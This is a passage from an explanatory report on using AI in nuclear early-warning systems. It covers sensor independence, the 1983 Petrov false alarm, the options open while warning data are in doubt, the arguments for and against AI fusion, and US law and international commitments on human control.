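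The instruction acknowledges that false reports "can never be eliminated" but repeatedly calls for "unambiguous" information. Hayes considers that expectation unrealistic. It could also do harm if crews come to believe they are not allowed to pass on a report marked as doubtful.

### When one AI layer reads both sensors

Several projects have moved towards a single software layer that reads data from many kinds of sensors. CSIS reports that US Northern Command ran experiments in July 2021 that combined global sensor networks, AI and cloud computing. Hruby and Miller cite a report that NORAD was working with the Defense Innovation Unit on Pathfinder, a system that would fuse military, commercial and government sensor data for early warning.

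The two-sensor rule can fail even when both sensors work correctly, if all the data people see have passed through one learned model. A mistake in that model can then show both an infrared and a radar detection of a missile that does not exist. The shared fault in the 9 percent case could be a mistake of this kind.

Sensors can also become less independent when the software works as intended. Suppose a satellite alarm makes the software search the radar data for a faint echo at the predicted position. This helps it find real missiles but also makes it more likely to accept noise as confirmation. If the chance of a false radar confirmation after a false satellite alarm rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the chance that a warning is real drops from 99.9 percent to 50 percent.

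Hypersonic missiles may make the rule harder to follow. Ground radars detect them later in flight than ballistic missiles, so Hruby and Miller suggest that warning of them might depend on two kinds of sensor in space. The two could still measure different physical effects, but if they share a satellite, a relay station or ground software, one failure could affect both, and the buyer should count them as partly dependent.

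A designer can avoid most of this by keeping the sensors' own alarms and running the AI layer alongside them. Each sensor's software then sends its alarm straight to people, as the direct feeds did during the false alerts of June 1980. An assessor can test this arrangement by inserting a false missile into a copy of the fusion layer's output and timing how long a crew takes to notice that the sensors' separate displays don't show it.

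The assessor should also check how the network handles duplicate reports. Under the 2011 instruction, the network sends a report of each event over a fast route and a slower one more likely to survive an attack, and the receiving centre deletes the second copy. If the deletion fails, one detection may look like two.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was on duty at the system's command centre, Serpukhov-15, near Moscow. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes a howling siren and a screen flashing "launch". Petrov judged the alarm false. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors so or kept the alarm to himself until it proved false.

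Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight on high-altitude clouds, in a rare alignment with the satellites' orbits. The five missile detections therefore all came from the same error by one kind of sensor. The Soviet military later corrected the problem by checking the data against those from a geostationary satellite, which viewed the same area from another angle.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve a massive salvo, so five missiles made little sense. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. After several minutes, ground radar had detected nothing to confirm the warning.

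The small number of missiles was probably Petrov's best evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the tension of that month made the alarm alone as likely to be real as false. If one real attack in 100 would have started with so few missiles, and 90 percent of faults would have shown so few, the chance of an attack fell from 50 percent to about 1 percent. This result depends on what he believed about American plans. If one attack in ten would have started with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, the chance would still have been 10 percent.

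The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it appears. Soviet ground radars couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon, which is where a missile from the United States would have been for much of its flight, so in the first minutes they would have shown nothing whether or not there was an attack. The lack of detections became informative only once real missiles should have come into view.

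SIPRI (2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites Petrov to show that human judgement matters. He was right that night, but one success does not establish how often duty officers are right, and the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a small real attack. A second kind of sensor with an earlier view would have been a more dependable safeguard than relying on which officer was on duty.

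### The choices while data are in doubt

A duty officer or leader with a doubtful warning can do five things. The table assumes a decision window of 15 minutes. The other times and detection rates are invented to allow a comparison:

| Choice | Time it uses | Attacks missed | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait to see whether the alarm clears | 5 minutes | None, if time remains to decide | If three quarters of false alarms clear, a remaining alarm is 4% likely to be real instead of 1% |
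| Seek a second kind of source | 8 minutes, until the missile comes into its view | 2 in 100 instead of 1, plus all that the second source can't see | Up to 99.9% confidence if the sources are independent |
| Drop the suspect sensor | Under 1 minute | All that only this sensor can see | Stops known false data |
| Fall back to simpler processing | 2 minutes, if it is already running | 5 in 100 if it detects 95% | Bypasses a fault in the more complex software |
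| Take only reversible steps | None | None | Keeps other options open |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the officer can name the next piece of evidence and when it should arrive. Otherwise, waiting five minutes uses up a third of the window and leaves the alarm almost as doubtful as before.

If dropping a sensor leaves only one kind working, the two-sensor rule can't be met. The command can either accept warnings from the remaining kind, at 1 percent confidence, or treat every warning as unconfirmed until the repair. The second option carries little risk in peacetime, when a ten-hour outage has a one in a million chance of coinciding with an attack at the illustrative base rate. In a crisis with a rate of one attack per 10,000 hours, the chance rises to one in 1,000. Commands should therefore do maintenance in quiet periods and decide beforehand which option to use if a sensor fails in a crisis.

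The US procedures that Hayes describes allow a unit in the regional warning network to switch off its own message system if a fault keeps producing false reports. The unit must also immediately report any loss of capability that it expects to last more than two minutes. Otherwise, the recipients could mistake its silence for the absence of missiles.

The 2011 instruction describes two fixed ground sites for processing the satellite data, one in charge and one in reserve. If both fail completely, staff follow prepared rules for releasing warnings and reporting them by voice, though the details are redacted. Staff can also pass sensor data by voice if the data lines or central computers fail. Such planning is necessary because outages do happen, as in December 2010 and January 2011, when burst water pipes at Strategic Command's headquarters caused significant outages and displaced staff for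 several days.

Voice reports carry less detail and take longer, but a software fault can't alter them on the way. A simple fixed rule can likewise serve as a backup to a learned model. If the rule runs all the time beside the model, its output is available at once, whereas a crew that has to start it under pressure may need most of the 15 minutes. Crews also have to practise with it, because people who have used only the fused picture may be slow to read the plain one.

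Reversible steps include calling leaders to a conference and preparing bombers to take off. A command can recall a bomber but not a ballistic missile. However, an opponent may see the bombers moving and conclude that an attack is coming. Steps the opponent can't observe, such as waking an adviser or opening a second communications line, are safer to take on weak evidence.

Leaders can also avoid having to act on warning data at all. Hruby and Miller describe a proposal called "decide under attack" by James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral. While missiles were thought to be in flight, the president would decide what should happen if he or she were killed. Nobody would carry out the order until several nuclear explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed. A false warning would not cause a launch, because no explosions would follow. The drawback is that an attack might destroy missiles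 in silos before they could be used, so the policy suits countries with submarines or other forces that can survive a first strike.

Countries differ in how much they need such a change. SIPRI says Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning, whereas France has no such policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. China's extra time may be shrinking. The Jamestown Foundation, citing the US Department of Defense, says China is developing a posture of launching a counterstrike before an enemy's first warhead explodes, which would expose it to the same danger of false alarms.

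### The case for AI in nuclear warning

Supporters of using AI argue that more satellites and radars improve the chance of detecting a missile, but people may be unable to combine the data in time. Hruby and Miller argue that AI could fuse the data quickly, compare a suspected launch's heat with that of earlier launches from the same place, and help distinguish missiles from decoys and natural phenomena. If AI does this faster than people, leaders have more time to think. Hruby and Miller conclude that using AI with today's warning sensors would probably make nuclear war less likely, provided governments manage the risks.

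Patil and Rawat (2025) make the related claim that AI could reduce false alarms and potentially prevent accidental launches. Filtering alone would help less than they suggest. Even the 80 percent cut in false alarms reported for Northrop Grumman's software would raise the chance that a single sensor's alarm was real from 1 percent to only 5 percent.

The stronger argument for using AI is that it could help find failing sensors. Agahi, drawing on work by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that AI could check sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate a malfunction. In the example with two sensors and a shared fault, software that caught 90 percent of the shared faults would raise the chance that a warning was real from 9 to 50 percent. Such software might have flagged the implausible missile numbers in 1980, or noticed in 1983 that the launches appeared only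 when sunlight came from a certain angle.

That result depends on the software recognising failures it has not encountered before. Hruby and Miller acknowledge that there is little data on warning-system failures, so developers would have to simulate such failures carefully. The monitor also has to run on separate equipment, or the fault it is meant to detect could disable it.

### The case against

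SIPRI argues that AI raises the risk of nuclear escalation more by undermining the conditions people need to exercise judgement than by removing people from decisions. This concern applies even if no machine is allowed to launch missiles. The software selects what people see, its reasoning may be opaque, and they may have too little time to question it even when they understand how it works. Automation bias then makes them more likely to accept the result.

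In the two-sensor calculation, for example, software that wrongly treats the sensors as independent would report 99.9 percent confidence when the correct figure is 9 percent. A president would see the higher figure on the screen but not the assumption behind it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI throughout the system may create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders.

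SIPRI also distinguishes puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as what an enemy intends. AI is better at puzzles. The base rate in a crisis is largely a mystery, so a model's estimate of it relies on a guess about the part of the answer that matters most.

SIPRI's paper mainly concerns military AI outside nuclear systems, so its conclusions do not come from a study of warning software. They are still relevant because, as the paper notes, US warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) accepts that AI enhances strategic warning while adding new vulnerability and uncertainty.

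The two sides disagree most clearly about whether AI will give leaders more time to decide. Hruby and Miller expect that faster processing will, while SIPRI expects faster systems to push leaders into faster decisions. Either could be right, depending on how the procedure sets the deadline. If AI confirms a launch three minutes earlier and the deadline still depends on when the missiles will land, leaders gain three minutes, but they gain no time if the procedure calls for a decision within a fixed time after the alert. A government can find out which applies by timing its own exercises before and after it installs the software.

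Better sensors can also make an opponent more nervous. Hruby and Miller warn that AI combined with advanced satellite imagery could reveal mobile missiles before launch. A country that relied on such missiles might fear losing them and decide to launch on warning, using data that may be worse than its opponent's.

There is more agreement on the limits. Hruby and Miller reject automated retaliation. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, supports using AI to understand how conflicts escalate but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, says AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand the risks better. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes some of those risks as inherent in machine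 learning, which implies that better engineering alone can't remove them.

This evidence supports using AI to watch for faulty sensors, but gives little support for using it to give leaders one combined confidence figure. If a monitor misses a fault, the separate alarms stay as they were, whereas a wrong combined figure can hide the disagreement between them that would have revealed the error. However, a monitor should not be able to silence a sensor on its own, because it could suppress a real warning.

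### US law and international commitments

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the U.S. defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, addresses AI in nuclear command. The first of its two parts, which creates no duty, expresses the opinion of Congress that AI offers opportunities to strengthen the security of early warning networks, among other things, but that particular care is necessary.

The other part says it is US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways this could happen: through the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, or a weakening of the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

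The section contains no ban, test standard, reporting requirement or penalty. It also barely addresses the data a president sees. It protects human action that comes after the president's decision, and it mentions communications from commanders but not from sensors. A fusion system that displayed 99.9 percent when the correct figure was 9 percent could arguably comply, because the president would still decide and people would still carry out the order. A stricter reading is possible if the two-sensor rule counts as a nuclear safeguard, a term the section does not define.

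Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls Section 1638 the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and says it ensures that final authorisation remains under human control. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the section, and its description is stronger than the section's text. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* wanted the policy to cover all strategic decisions about escalating violence. Congress passes a new defence authorisation act every year, so anyone relying on Section 1638 needs to check later acts for changes.

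International commitments are also general. SIPRI reports that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It cites a 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a blueprint from a September 2024 summit on military AI, and the Chinese account of a meeting between Presidents Xi and Biden in November 2024. The Arms Control Association describes the consensus as nonbinding.

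*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (Deen, 2026) reports that the United Nations considers integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications an unacceptable risk. That position is hard to reconcile with Section 1638, which presents AI in early warning networks as an opportunity.

SIPRI found that states have also not agreed on what human control means or how to put it into practice. A person who approves a launch based on one fused alert is formally in control. A more useful commitment would specify what that person must have, such as separate alarms from two kinds of sensor that reach people without passing through the same model. Inspectors could check compliance using a wiring diagram and a software list, though few governments would let foreigners see either.

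As a smaller first step, Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with each other. Each would then know, for example, whether the other's bombers take off as a routine precaution after an unconfirmed alarm. A state could disclose the order of its steps without publishing detection thresholds or coverage maps, which would help an attacker. The United States did much the same when it released the redacted 2011 instruction.
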